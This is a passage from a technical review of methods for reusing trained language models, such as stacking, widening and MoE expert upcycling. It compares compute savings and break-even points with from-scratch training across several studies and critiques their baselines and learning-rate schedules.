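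The baseline is the full-width model trained from scratch on the same total number of tokens, so the comparison includes the compute used in the narrow stage. Yu and colleagues report better benchmark results than this baseline and up to 35% less training compute. If the model is widened halfway through training, a 35% saving would mean that the narrow model used 30% as much compute per token as the wide one.

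### Adding experts to an existing MoE

*Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) doubles the number of experts in a trained MoE. The method copies experts and the router weights that select them, and adds a little random noise to the copies' router biases. The attention blocks, the other parts of the model and the number of experts active for each token stay the same.

Expanding the model changes its outputs even though the experts are copied exactly. Suppose the router sends a token to its two highest-scoring experts, A and B. After the expansion, A and its copy have almost the same score and both rank above B, so the token goes to them and B no longer contributes. This probably explains much of the initial rise in loss. Dwivedi and colleagues put the rise below 0.01 in practice, but the training loss in their largest run rose from 1.32 to 1.38. That was still far below the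 10.5 of a randomly initialised model, and the expanded model overtook the unexpanded one within 22 billion tokens.

The noise in the router biases helps the copies diverge by sending them different tokens, and bias-based load balancing ensures that every copy receives some tokens. Also copying an expert's Adam averages would tend to keep the copies similar, as it does with duplicated neurons. Dwivedi and colleagues also tried about 20 ways of making the copies differ from the start, but none lowered the final loss by more than 0.001 compared with plain copying.

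Duplicating the most useful experts more often, as judged by the size of their gradients, worked better than giving every expert one copy. In a model with 1 billion total parameters, after continued training a quarter as long as the source's training, this method closed 26.5% of the gap to a 64-expert model trained from scratch, compared with 8.2% for one copy each. Giving the new experts random weights left the model worse than if no experts had been added.

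The main experiment expanded an MoE from 32 to 64 experts, which raised its total parameters from 7 billion to 13 billion. The original model had about 1 billion active parameters and had been trained on 380 billion tokens. One baseline kept 32 experts throughout, and the other trained all 64 from scratch. Both were trained on the same total number of tokens as the expanded model.

| Continuation | Model | GPU-hours | Validation loss | Average on 11 benchmarks |
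|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 billion tokens | 32 experts throughout | 21,168 | 1.339 | 48.5 |
| 190 billion tokens | Expanded from 32 to 64 | 27,888 | 1.305 | 52.1 |
| 190 billion tokens | 64 experts from scratch | 41,328 | 1.308 | 53.4 |
| 380 billion tokens | 32 experts throughout | 28,224 | 1.301 | 52.9 |
| 380 billion tokens | Expanded from 32 to 64 | 41,664 | 1.263 | 56.4 |
| 380 billion tokens | 64 experts from scratch | 55,104 | 1.267 | 56.7 |

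Dwivedi and colleagues claim that expanding a trained model saves about 32% of the GPU-hours and matches the benchmark scores of a model trained from scratch. Their GPU-hours give that saving for the shorter continuation, but there the expanded model scores 1.3 points lower. With the longer continuation, the gap narrows to 0.3 points and the saving falls to 24%. These savings count the source model's training, and excluding it raises them to 67% and 50%. The 24% and 50% figures rely on GPU-hours extrapolated from the shorter continuation, assuming the same hours per token.

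The expansion saves training time but not FLOP. Each token uses two experts before and after the expansion, so the 6 × N × D estimate gives about the same compute for the expanded and from-scratch runs. The 64-expert model takes 4.2 seconds per step, against 2.2 for the smaller model, because it needs more memory and more communication between GPUs. Better MoE software or faster connections could therefore shrink the time saving without changing how either model learns.

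In a smaller test with one active expert per token, Dwivedi and colleagues also found that starting from an MoE worked better than upcycling a dense model to the same architecture. The upcycled dense model's final loss was 0.026 higher when each token used a quarter of the experts, and 0.241 higher when each token used about 3% of them. They suggest that very sparse models may need several doublings. *EMO* (2026) builds several expansions into a single training schedule, on the argument that adding many experts in one step is too abrupt. For depth, by contrast, Du and colleagues found that a single step worked better.

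The results also differ on whether an early jump in loss predicts a worse final model. Across 65 of Dwivedi and colleagues' runs, those with a higher loss just after expansion tended to finish with a higher loss (rank correlation 0.80). In SPARKLING, the versions that started better finished worse, and stacking beat other kinds of growth despite its spike in loss. A developer therefore can't choose between growth methods just by comparing losses right after copying.

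### The learning-rate objection

Kaddour and colleagues argue that many reported speed-ups come from unfair baselines. Loss drops as the learning rate decays towards the end of training, so a model evaluated mid-schedule looks worse than it would if its training had been planned to end there. Suppose a growth method and a baseline both train for 100,000 steps, and the growth method finishes sooner because its early steps take less compute. If a researcher compares the two models when the growth method finishes, the baseline's learning rate is still high. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in several papers, including the one that introduced progressive stacking.

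Every method had a fixed amount of time on a reference GPU, and the learning rate decayed fully by the end of it. The tests of progressive stacking used a BERT-style model with 120 million parameters and T5-Base, a Google model that turns one text into another. Stacking reached the lowest training loss on both, but its lead had almost vanished by 24 hours. The table shows average scores after further training on two sets of language tasks, GLUE for BERT and Super-Natural-Instructions for T5.

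| Model and method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT from scratch | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| BERT with stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| T5 from scratch | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| T5 with stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

The T5 results fit the objection, since a lead of 4.7 points became a small deficit, but the BERT results don't, because stacking's advantage grew with the budget. Kaddour and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method improved the results after 24 hours. The baseline's score varied by about 1.1 points between repeated runs, as much as the gap between the two methods, and on a harder set of tasks they were almost level. The models were also very small by current standards and each trained on one GPU, so the experiment shows that a speed-up can disappear under a fair schedule, but not that it will at larger scales.

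*Stacking Your Transformers* doesn't answer the objection. Du and colleagues planned very long schedules and trained until the computers were needed for more urgent jobs, so the learning rate never finished decaying. This doesn't clearly bias the comparison towards stacking, because if both 7B models followed the same schedule, the from-scratch model had a slightly lower learning rate at 300 billion tokens than the stacked model had at 194 billion. Still, the large saving depends on a small gap in loss, which could change if each run finished its own schedule.

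| Study | Baseline | Source's compute counted? | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Target trained from scratch, compared at equal loss | Yes | No, the learning rate never fully decayed |
| Yu and colleagues | Target trained from scratch on equal total tokens | Yes | Yes, if the baseline's rate decays by the end |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Target trained from scratch on equal total tokens | Yes for 32%, no for 67% | Yes |
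| Liang and colleagues | Dense model with equal parameters, tokens and FLOP | Yes | Largely, since both complete one schedule |

Dwivedi and colleagues give the clearest answer. They end every training stage with a decay phase and measure GPU-hours. Kaddour and colleagues' test would give the 64-expert baseline only the 27,888 GPU-hours that the expanded model used, enough to train the baseline on about 385 billion tokens. The baseline's loss should then be higher than the 1.308 it reached with 570 billion tokens, while the expanded model reached 1.305. The expanded model should therefore have the lower loss in this test too, though its benchmark advantage is less certain.

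### Precursors and finished models

Most of these experiments grow a precursor, a small model trained only as the first stage of a larger run. A finished older model differs in that it may have trained on trillions of tokens, its learning rate has already decayed, and the compute that trained it has been used whether or not the developer reuses the model.

The precursors in *Stacking Your Transformers* take very little compute to train. For a model like Llama 2 7B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, Du and colleagues recommend a precursor a quarter of the size, trained on 11 billion tokens. This would use about 0.14% of the larger model's training compute, so counting it would barely change the savings. They also found that training the precursor for too long raises the final loss when the total budget is fixed. But longer precursor training leaves less compute for the larger model, so this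 result can't show whether a longer-trained precursor would be better or worse if its compute didn't come out of the same budget.

The source in the main expert-doubling experiment is closer to a finished model. It was trained on 380 billion tokens, its learning rate had decayed, and its first stage used about half the total GPU-hours of the shorter run. In smaller tests with a source trained for 50,000 steps, Dwivedi and colleagues found that another 5,000 steps closed 35% of the gap to a from-scratch 64-expert model, 25,000 closed 84%, and about 50,000 closed 98%. A developer starting from a finished MoE will therefore probably need a long continuation. Dwivedi and colleagues also kept the source and continuation data similar, and warn that changing the data could cause new router problems.

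Reusing a finished model also restricts the shape of the new one. A developer who trains a precursor specifically for stacking can give it the final model's width and a quarter of its layers, so that the stacked model has normal proportions. A finished model already has normal proportions for its own size, so stacking it four times would make a model unusually deep for its width.

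## How long an upcycled model stays ahead of one trained from scratch

An upcycled MoE starts far ahead of the same MoE started from random weights. In one of Komatsuzaki and colleagues' image experiments, after each model had trained for about 14% of the time it took to train the source model, the upcycled model labelled 45.3% of held-out pictures correctly and the from-scratch model 23.8%. But the from-scratch model improves faster, so the lead shrinks.

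Three groups trained upcycled and from-scratch models for long enough to look for the break-even point, where the from-scratch model catches up. Although all three left the source model's compute out of the comparison, their break-even points range from about 25% to more than 100% of the number of tokens used to train the source model.

### T5 and vision models

For their main language experiment, Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained Google's T5 Base, which has 248 million parameters, for 1 million steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Upcycling then raised the parameter count to 2 billion. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted hidden tokens in C4 and, after fine-tuning, how they scored on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

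| Model | Extra training time, as a share of the source's | C4 accuracy | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0% | 67.97 | 77.17 |
| Dense model, trained further | 60% | 68.33 | 77.05 |
| Upcycled | 61% | 69.78 | 79.23 |
| MoE from scratch | 61% | 69.52 | 74.45 |
| Upcycled | 91% | 70.22 | 79.72 |
| MoE from scratch | 92% | 70.12 | 76.82 |
| Upcycled | 152% | 70.83 | 79.86 |

The paper's main claim is that upcycled models significantly outperform dense ones with additional training that uses about 50% of the compute used to train the source model. The table supports this for T5 Base, where upcycling beat further dense training by 2.2 points on SuperGLUE. For T5 Large, the advantage was only 0.4 points after about 60% extra training and reached 1.5 points only after over 90%.

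The upcycled model's lead over the from-scratch MoE on C4 fell from 0.26 points at 61% to 0.10 at about 91%. If the gap keeps closing at the same rate for each proportional increase in training time, it reaches zero at about 118%. This agrees with the paper's figure of about 120% and confirms that the figure marks the point where two equally long runs reach the same score. By 92%, the from-scratch model had passed the score that the upcycled model reached at 61%.

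Most of the saving had gone well before the break-even point. Interpolating between the two from-scratch scores suggests that the from-scratch model needed about 73% of the source's training time to match what the upcycled model achieved in 61%, a marginal saving of about a sixth. At 91%, the saving was about 6%. The break-even point is hard to locate precisely, since a shift of 0.1 points in the from-scratch scores would move it to roughly 90% or 150%, depending on the direction.

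The 120% figure also measures training time, not tokens. A million steps took 1.52 times as long in the upcycled model as in the dense one, so 120% of the dense model's training time covers about 0.8 million steps, or 80% of the number used to train the source.

On SuperGLUE, the upcycled model still led by 2.9 points at 91%, when its lead on C4 had almost disappeared. The from-scratch MoE scored slightly below the dense source model, despite predicting C4 much better. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning settings for the upcycled models, which may explain some of the SuperGLUE lead. But a developer who cares mainly about fine-tuned performance might put the break-even point much later than 120%.

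The vision experiments include a test that comes close to matching total compute. Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained a dense image model with 324 million parameters for seven epochs, or passes through the training data, then upcycled it to an MoE and trained it for seven more. It labelled 51.9% of held-out pictures correctly. An identical MoE trained from scratch reached 50.4% after seven epochs and 54.8% after 14. This version of the MoE used about as much compute per picture as the dense model. The upcycled model was therefore 1.5 points ahead if the dense model's training is left out of the comparison, but 2.9 points behind if it is included.

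### OLMo-1B after 2 trillion tokens

Later work used decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, which generate text one token at a time without a separate encoder to read the input. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tested upcycling while designing an open MoE at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. They took OLMo-1B, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, after 2 trillion tokens of training and converted it into an MoE with eight experts per layer, two of them active. They then trained this MoE on another 610 billion tokens and compared it with an MoE of the same configuration trained from random initial weights on 610 billion tokens.

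The from-scratch model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to lead at around 600 billion. The catch-up share was therefore 25% to 30%.

Muennighoff and colleagues contrast their 25% with Komatsuzaki and colleagues' 120%, but the 25% is a share of tokens and the 120% is a share of training time. An MoE with two active experts uses about 1.7 times as many parameters per token as its dense source, so training it on 25% of the tokens takes about 43% of the source's compute. Comparing compute with training time, or tokens with tokens, reduces the gap from nearly fivefold to about threefold.

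The experiment ended soon after the from-scratch model took the lead, so it gives almost no information about how large that lead would become. Training was also somewhat unstable. Both models lacked QK-Norm, a normalisation step in attention that helps stabilise training, and both used an initialisation scheme that Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced. In a separate test, a model with this scheme began to diverge at around 450 billion tokens, shortly before the crossing in the upcycling experiment. The instability could have affected one run more than the other and made the crossing earlier or later.

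Ai2 trained the final OLMoE model from scratch because it planned to use 5 trillion tokens, ten times the number at which the earlier from-scratch run had caught up with the upcycled one. It also wanted to change the settings that had caused instability. Developers can add QK-Norm to an existing model, but they can't change how its weights were initialised.

### Ai2's decision in 2026

Ai2 still trains its MoEs from scratch. Tao and colleagues explain why in the "Why We Do Not Upcycle" section of their October 2026 report. They expect to train for much longer than the roughly 500 billion tokens over which OLMoE's upcycled model led, and they say the equal-budget baseline is hard to beat. Upcycling would also tie the new model to the source's architecture and initialisation. Copied experts first have to diverge, whereas randomly initialised ones can develop alongside the router from the start.

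Tao and colleagues present no new upcycling experiment. They cite the OLMoE study as evidence that the head start fades, and several of them worked on both projects, so their decision not to upcycle does not independently confirm OLMoE's result. They say the decision applies to long runs, and that upcycling may still be attractive when a compatible checkpoint exists and the continuation is short.

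Unlike the argument about the equal-budget baseline, the argument about run length depends on exactly where OLMoE's curves crossed. It assumes that a result from a 1.3-billion-parameter source and eight full-width experts also holds for Ai2's newer designs, which have many more experts and up to 1.2 trillion total parameters.

### Skywork's two checkpoints

In *Skywork-MoE* (2024), Wei, Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Kunlun trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, saving its weights after 100 billion and 300 billion. They turned each checkpoint into an MoE with eight experts, two of them active, and compared both with an MoE trained from scratch.

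With a budget of 100 billion tokens, the from-scratch model performed about as well as the MoE made from the early checkpoint. Both overtook the MoE made from the late checkpoint, even though that checkpoint had trained three times as long as the early one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. The late-checkpoint MoE trained at a constant 0.0003, while the rates for the other two models started at peaks of 0.0018 and 0.003 and then decayed.

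With 300 billion tokens, the from-scratch MoE beat every upcycled one, including a late-checkpoint MoE that Wei and colleagues added for this comparison and trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0012. The added MoE did better than the one with the constant low rate.

They turned these results into a rule of thumb, using the estimate that the MoE needs about twice as many GPU-hours per token as the dense model:

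- If the MoE's training budget is much smaller than the cost of training the dense source, upcycle.
- If the MoE's budget is at least twice the dense source's cost, train from scratch.
- If there is no dense checkpoint yet, train from scratch.

The rule doesn't cover budgets between "much smaller" than the source's compute and twice that amount, so it doesn't recommend upcycling for every budget below double. The experiments suggest that the boundary varies. The early checkpoint had used a third as much compute as the full dense run, and 100 billion tokens of MoE training used two thirds as much. The from-scratch model therefore caught up with the model upcycled from the early checkpoint at about twice the source's compute, which matches the rule's threshold for training from scratch. Against the late checkpoint trained at the low learning rate, it was already ahead at two thirds of the source's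 compute.

Wei and colleagues' summary obscures this difference by saying the tie was with a model upcycled from a source that had used the full dense budget. The tied model came from the early checkpoint, which had used only a third of that budget.

### The results side by side

In every row of this table, the baseline is the same MoE architecture trained from random weights for as long as the upcycled model.

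| Experiment | Source parameters | Source tokens | Continuation tokens | Where the from-scratch run draws level | Share of source tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues, T5 Base | 0.25 billion | About 260 billion | Up to about 260 billion | About 200 billion | About 80% |
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues, image model | 0.32 billion | 7 epochs | 7 epochs | Later than 7 epochs | Over 100% |
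| Wei and colleagues, early checkpoint | 0.3 billion | 100 billion | 100 or 300 billion | About 100 billion | About 100% |
| Wei and colleagues, late checkpoint, low learning rate | 0.3 billion | 300 billion | 100 or 300 billion | Before 100 billion | Under 33% |
| Wei and colleagues, late checkpoint, higher learning rate | 0.3 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion | Before 300 billion | Under 100% |
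| Muennighoff and colleagues, OLMo-1B | 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 610 billion | About 500 billion | 25% |

The T5 token counts are based on 512 tokens per sequence, the standard T5 setting. They aren't strictly comparable with the other models' counts because T5 is trained to fill in missing pieces of text, while the other language models predict every next token.

OLMo-1B has the lowest definite share in the table, but its upcycled version stayed ahead for more tokens than any other upcycled language model. The share is low largely because it is divided by OLMo-1B's 2 trillion source tokens. A developer therefore can't forecast the crossing by multiplying a percentage from one of these experiments by the size of another source run. Applying OLMoE's 25% to Skywork's early checkpoint would give a crossing at 25 billion tokens, a quarter of the observed figure.

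### Which explanations have been tested

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that OLMo-1B was a poor source because it was heavily overtrained. It had been trained on about 1,500 tokens per parameter, compared with a usual compute-optimal figure of around 20. Its weights may have been so well suited to a dense model that upcycling could improve it only a little. But T5 Base and Skywork's late checkpoint had each been trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so overtraining relative to size doesn't clearly explain why the experiments' results differed.

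Liew and colleagues ran the best test of the effect of source tokens, varying their number while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They upcycled a 0.1-billion-parameter dense model after five different amounts of training and continued training each version for five different lengths. The MoEs whose source models had trained longer started with lower loss but then improved more slowly. This supports part of Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation, though at a much smaller scale.

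In Liew and colleagues' experiments, however, a longer-trained source still gave a better model after the same number of continuation tokens. This suggests that the low learning rate was why Skywork's late checkpoint did worse than its early one. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also varied how long the source was trained, using an image model, and found that upcycling's advantage over further dense training stayed fairly constant. That test had no from-scratch baseline, so it can't show whether the break-even point moved.

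Raising the learning rate improved both the MoE that Skywork started from a late checkpoint and the Nemotron model of He and colleagues, but neither team measured how far the change moved the break-even point. Wei and colleagues never trained an upcycled model at the from-scratch model's peak rate of 0.003, so part of the from-scratch model's advantage could still come from better settings.

The T5 comparison has a related problem. Komatsuzaki and colleagues decreased the learning rate with the inverse square root of the number of steps and continued the source's schedule after upcycling. If the from-scratch run began the same schedule at step zero, its learning rate was about 1.5 times the upcycled model's when it caught up. They give the higher rate as one reason the from-scratch model learned faster, but they didn't test this by restarting the upcycled model's schedule. Changing the rate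 for the experts or routers alone generally made the results worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues also point to differences in architecture. T5 has an encoder as well as a decoder, and its encoder used Expert Choice routing, in which experts pick tokens, whereas in OLMoE tokens pick experts. No group has compared break-even points with both designs, so this remains conjecture. In the seven-epoch image experiment, upcycled models with the two kinds of routing scored 52.8% and 52.9%. Skywork's MoEs also let tokens pick experts, yet the early checkpoint had a catch-up share of about 100%, so this kind of routing doesn't always lead to an early crossing.

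The models also combine their experts' outputs differently. Wei and colleagues rescale the weights on the active experts to sum to 1, which preserves the source model's outputs, but OLMoE's published formula omits this step. If the upcycling test used that formula without a correction, each MoE layer's initial output was about a quarter of the dense block's. This could have held the upcycled model back and let the model trained from scratch catch up sooner, but Muennighoff and colleagues don't discuss it.

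The effect of changing the training data is also unknown, because none of these experiments varied it while tracking the break-even point. The data could matter for developers who reuse public checkpoints. *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024) notes that the original training data for these checkpoints is typically unavailable and that their learning rates have already decayed, which makes the T5 results difficult to apply. A from-scratch model is also trained only on the new data, so it may catch up sooner if that data is better than the checkpoint's original data.

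The break-even point may also depend on the experts' initial weights. Muennighoff and colleagues added noise to the copied weights without improving the result. But *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) reports that MoEs with partly re-randomised experts stayed ahead of from-scratch models throughout its tests.

All three groups left out the compute used to train the source checkpoint when they measured their crossings, so that omission can't explain why their results disagree. It does help explain why some papers report much larger savings. In *Llama 3 Meets MoE* (2024), upcycling Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens took 11,000 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1.6 million to train the MoE from scratch on Llama 3's entire dataset. The ratio is about 145, but the entire dataset contains about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as were used for upcycling. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how long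 each model trains, and doesn't show how long a from-scratch model would need to reach the same quality.

Short runs can also favour upcycling because they end before the from-scratch model catches up. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports much faster convergence from upcycling in an MoE with 0.8 billion active and 17 billion total parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. OLMoE's upcycled model was also ahead at 100 billion tokens and stayed ahead for another 400 billion.

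## Why reused weights can learn more slowly, and what helps

A mixture of experts benefits from its extra parameters only if its experts learn to do different things. Plain upcycling gives every expert in a layer the same weights. This duplication is a likely cause of the slower learning, but it can't be the only one, because dense models, which have no experts, also learn more slowly when they start from reused weights.

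### Experts that start out identical

Suppose a layer has two identical experts, A and B, and the router sends each token to one of them. A batch contains 100 tokens of code and 100 of prose. On its own, each code token would raise a particular weight by 3 units, and each prose token would raise it by 1. If the router sends 60 code tokens and 40 prose tokens to A and the rest to B, the increase averaged over each expert's tokens is 2.2 in A and 1.8 in B, so the two copies of the weight end up only 0.4 apart. If A took all the code and B all the prose, the increases would be 3 and 1, and the copies would end up 2 apart.

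The router does little at first to speed up this separation. It gets no gradient from the prediction loss while the experts are identical, and the load-balancing penalty only evens out how many tokens each expert receives. *Marco-MoE*'s claim that identical copies have no initial variation in their gradients holds only if the copies also receive the same tokens. Randomly initialised experts, by contrast, produce different outputs for every token from the first step.

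Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, measured how similar the updates to different experts were when fine-tuning upcycled models on legal and biomedical tasks. In one of the two model families, the updates were 36.83% similar for copied experts and 0.03% similar for randomly initialised ones. But the more varied experts didn't clearly make a better model, as copied experts scored slightly higher on biomedical tests and slightly lower on legal ones. Fine-tuning is also much shorter than the runs in which upcycled models lose their lead.

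Longer runs show the effect in the routing. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues recorded which experts processed Japanese text, English text and code in MoEs built from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With random initial weights, some experts came to specialise mainly in one kind of text. In the plain upcycled model, two experts in each layer processed nearly all the tokens when the load-balancing penalty was applied across the whole model. Applying the penalty to each layer separately spread the tokens almost evenly, but experts outside the last layer still didn't specialise. The two versions had similar losses over 40 billion tokens, so using all eight nearly identical experts was apparently no better than using two.

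Better routing can make the experts diverge a little more. Ran and colleagues found that their attention-based routers lowered the similarity of experts' outputs by about 4% in two of the deeper layers. This measurement doesn't show how much of their model's two-point gain in average score came from more varied experts.

### Source models that are hard to change

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found the slowdown in dense models. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then either continued training them on code or mathematics, or enlarged them by stacking or widening and continued on web text. Models trained for longer in the first stage started the second with a lower loss but improved more slowly. The paper expresses this effect with an interaction term in a scaling law. Stacked models slowed down more than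 models that continued on code.

To look for a cause, they measured the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all of a model's weights. Models that started from longer-trained checkpoints had larger norms during the second stage. This happened both when they continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on code and when they stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model to double its size. In one sentence of the appendix, they describe the norms as decreasing with the number of tokens used to train the source checkpoint, but in the main text and both captions they describe an increase. They suggest that long training leaves the weights in a steep region, where small changes have large effects and further improvement is difficult.

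The result is a correlation, because Liew and Kato didn't alter the norms to see whether learning sped up. Their models' learning still slowed down even though they already used normalisation layers and gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's overall size. Large gradients also don't obviously imply slow learning, because a steep slope can mean that the loss can fall quickly, and the Adam optimiser cancels much of the difference in gradient size.

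Other measurements gave less support to the idea of a steep region. The size of the weights rose and then fell as source training went on. The jitter in the training curves, a rough sign of how sharply the loss changes around the current weights, showed no clear trend. A more direct estimate of that sharpness was only loosely related to the number of source tokens for code, mathematics and stacking. Repeated data probably isn't the cause, since training the enlarged models on fresh web text instead of the source's own data made little difference.

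Liew and Kato also built a toy model of the slowdown. It treats language as a tree of features, each of which the model learns by seeing it once, with rarer features deeper in the tree. If every branch splits into k more, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as D^−α, where

α = λ / log k

and λ sets how quickly features become rarer with depth. They assume that source training multiplies k by a power of D1, the number of source tokens, because it uncovers more features. If k rises to its square, log k doubles and α halves. With α at 0.3, doubling the tokens removes 19% of the remaining reducible loss. With α at 0.15, it removes only 10%. The toy model reproduces the observed pattern, but only because of the assumption that source training makes the tree bushier, which nobody has tested in a real network.

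Some related problems were known before anyone studied upcycled language models. In 2020, Ash and Adams found that image networks started from previously trained weights did worse on new images than networks started from random weights. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues found that training on ordinary text could reduce a model's ability to learn code, which they called ossification. In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune. These findings make it plausible that long training itself reduces a network's ability to learn, but none of the studies tested copied experts or measured a break-even point.

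A developer who hasn't yet trained the source model may be able to make it easier to change later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model were trained with three strengths of decay and three learning rates, then each was fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterwards. Nobody has reported whether stronger decay also helps upcycling, and a developer who downloads a finished checkpoint can't change the decay it was trained with.

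### Raising the learning rate again

Raising a finished checkpoint's low learning rate makes updates larger, which can undo some of what the model has learned, and Liew and Kato often saw the loss rise before it fell. Keeping the rate low avoids this, but they got worse results when they held it at the checkpoint's final value, both in continued training on code and in stacking, as He and colleagues had found with upcycling.

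Their schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of training, then lowers it to a tenth over roughly the last 10% of steps. This let them start the second stage from a checkpoint saved before the decay, without raising the rate again. Without that increase, the coefficient that measures how much source tokens slow later learning fell from 0.017 to 0.009 for stacking and stayed at 0.004 for code. The other fitted constants also changed, so the comparison is only rough. The results suggest that raising the rate contributes to the slowdown in stacked models but doesn't fully explain it.

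In Nakamura and colleagues' smallest experiment, plain upcycling still learned more slowly than the other methods, even though the learning rate hardly had to rise after the model was copied. They planned the learning-rate schedule of their 152-million-parameter source model for about 2.1 trillion tokens but copied the model after 1 trillion, when the scheduled rate was about 0.00017. The upcycled model's rate peaked at 0.0002.

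### Drop-Upcycling

Drop-Upcycling makes the experts different by replacing part of each one with random weights. Modern feed-forward blocks usually expand the token's vector with two matrices instead of one, and a third shrinks it back. In the 1.5-billion-parameter source, the expanded vector has 7,168 inner values. After copying the block into every expert, the procedure treats each expert separately:

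1. Choose a random share r of the inner values. With r at 0.5, that is 3,584 of them.
2. Find all the weights that produce or use the chosen values, and calculate their mean and standard deviation separately for each matrix.
3. Discard those weights and draw new ones from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations.
4. Keep all the other weights, add a randomly initialised router and continue training.

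The same choice applies to all three matrices, so each inner value keeps either all of its original weights or none. Because the choice differs between experts, two active experts with r at 0.5 share about a quarter of the original inner values. The new model doesn't reproduce the source's outputs, so the method gives up some of the head start to let the experts diverge.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the source models on 1 trillion tokens and the MoEs on another 500 billion. Each MoE had eight experts per layer, two of them active. The table gives average scores on 12 Japanese and English tasks.

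| Starting weights | From 152M source | From 1.5B source | From 3.7B source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.6 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Plain copies | 17.9 | 37.4 | Not tested |
| Copies with added noise | 18.6 | 39.1 | Not tested |
| Drop-Upcycling, r = 0.5 | 19.7 | 40.3 | 44.4 |
| Drop-Upcycling, r = 1.0 | 18.9 | 38.9 | Not tested |

With half the weights redrawn, the loss fell about as steeply as in the from-scratch model, which never caught up. The comparison may still be biased towards reuse, because all the MoEs had the same peak learning rate and the paper reports no separate tuning for the from-scratch models. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, gave their from-scratch models a higher peak learning rate than any of their upcycled ones.

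The bottom row of the table is the best evidence that identical experts are part of the problem. With r at 1.0, the method redraws all the expert weights and keeps only the source's attention blocks, embeddings and other shared parts. After 500 billion tokens, this had worked better at both sizes than plain copying, which keeps all the expert weights.

Nakamura and colleagues compared six values of r, the fraction of each expert that is redrawn, from 0 to 1 in runs of 150 billion tokens. Redrawing 10% or 25% worked well early on, but 50% overtook both and finished best at both model sizes. Redrawing 75% or more lost too much of what the source model had learned. The best ratio may depend on the length of the run, since a shorter run leaves less time to relearn what was lost.

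### The compute claim

In the paper's headline result, an upcycled MoE with 5.9 billion active parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter dense model with about a quarter of the training compute. The MoE averaged 44.4 and the dense model 44.5. The MoE's continued training used 1.98 × 10²² FLOP, 27% of the dense model's 7.43 × 10²². But training the 3.7-billion-parameter source model took another 2.70 × 10²² FLOP. Counting both stages raises the ratio to 63%, so the saving is 37% instead of 73%.

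Even this saving is probably an overestimate, because the dense model was scored partway through its learning-rate schedule, while the MoE had completed its decay. The dense model's learning rate was due to decay over about 2.1 trillion tokens, but the comparison uses its score after 805 billion, when the scheduled rate was still about 70% of its peak. Kaddour and colleagues criticised this kind of unequal comparison in research on model growth.

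A fairer comparison is with the 3.7-billion-parameter dense model after its full 2.1 trillion tokens. The dense model used 5.58 × 10²² FLOP and scored 41.1, while the two-stage route used 4.68 × 10²² FLOP and scored 44.4. Converting the dense model to an MoE was therefore better than continuing to train it, even counting all the compute.

Neither comparison isolates the value of the copied weights, because an MoE generally performs better than a dense model trained with the same compute. The equal-budget baseline would be an MoE trained from scratch with the full 4.68 × 10²² FLOP, enough for about 1.2 trillion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues trained their from-scratch MoE on only 500 billion tokens.

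### Noise and other ways to make experts differ

Noise upcycling adds small random numbers to some of the copied weights instead of replacing them. Nakamura and colleagues did this to half the weights, using noise as large as their dense models' initial random weights. The average score rose by 0.7 points at the smaller model size and 1.7 at the larger. However, Komatsuzaki and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues saw no benefit from adding noise.

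Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DivMoE*, tested Drop-Upcycling separately. After 500 billion tokens of training, an MoE made with it from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 49.1 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for plain upcycling. The method of He and colleagues, which splits the block into narrow experts and redraws no weights, reached 50.5. The MoE trained from scratch averaged 20.7, but the others started from a model whose family was trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. The from-scratch MoE also scored 30.5 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where guessing would give about 50, so it may have failed at the answer format as well as the content.

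Drop-Upcycling with narrow experts scored only 21.8 in the same test. Lou and colleagues attribute the low score to using a single source model, but He and colleagues' narrow experts also came from a single source. *Marco-MoE* describes successful models made with a narrow-expert version of Drop-Upcycling that enlarges the expert weights to correct the shrunken output and starts the router at zero. The low score may therefore reflect how Lou and colleagues adapted the method.

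The paper's own method starts with experts that already differ. It trains four copies of the dense model on different subjects, using 10 billion tokens for each, and splits each copy's feed-forward block in two. The router must choose its two active experts from different subjects. This model averaged 54.3, the highest score in the test, after training on 540 billion tokens, including those used for the specialist copies.

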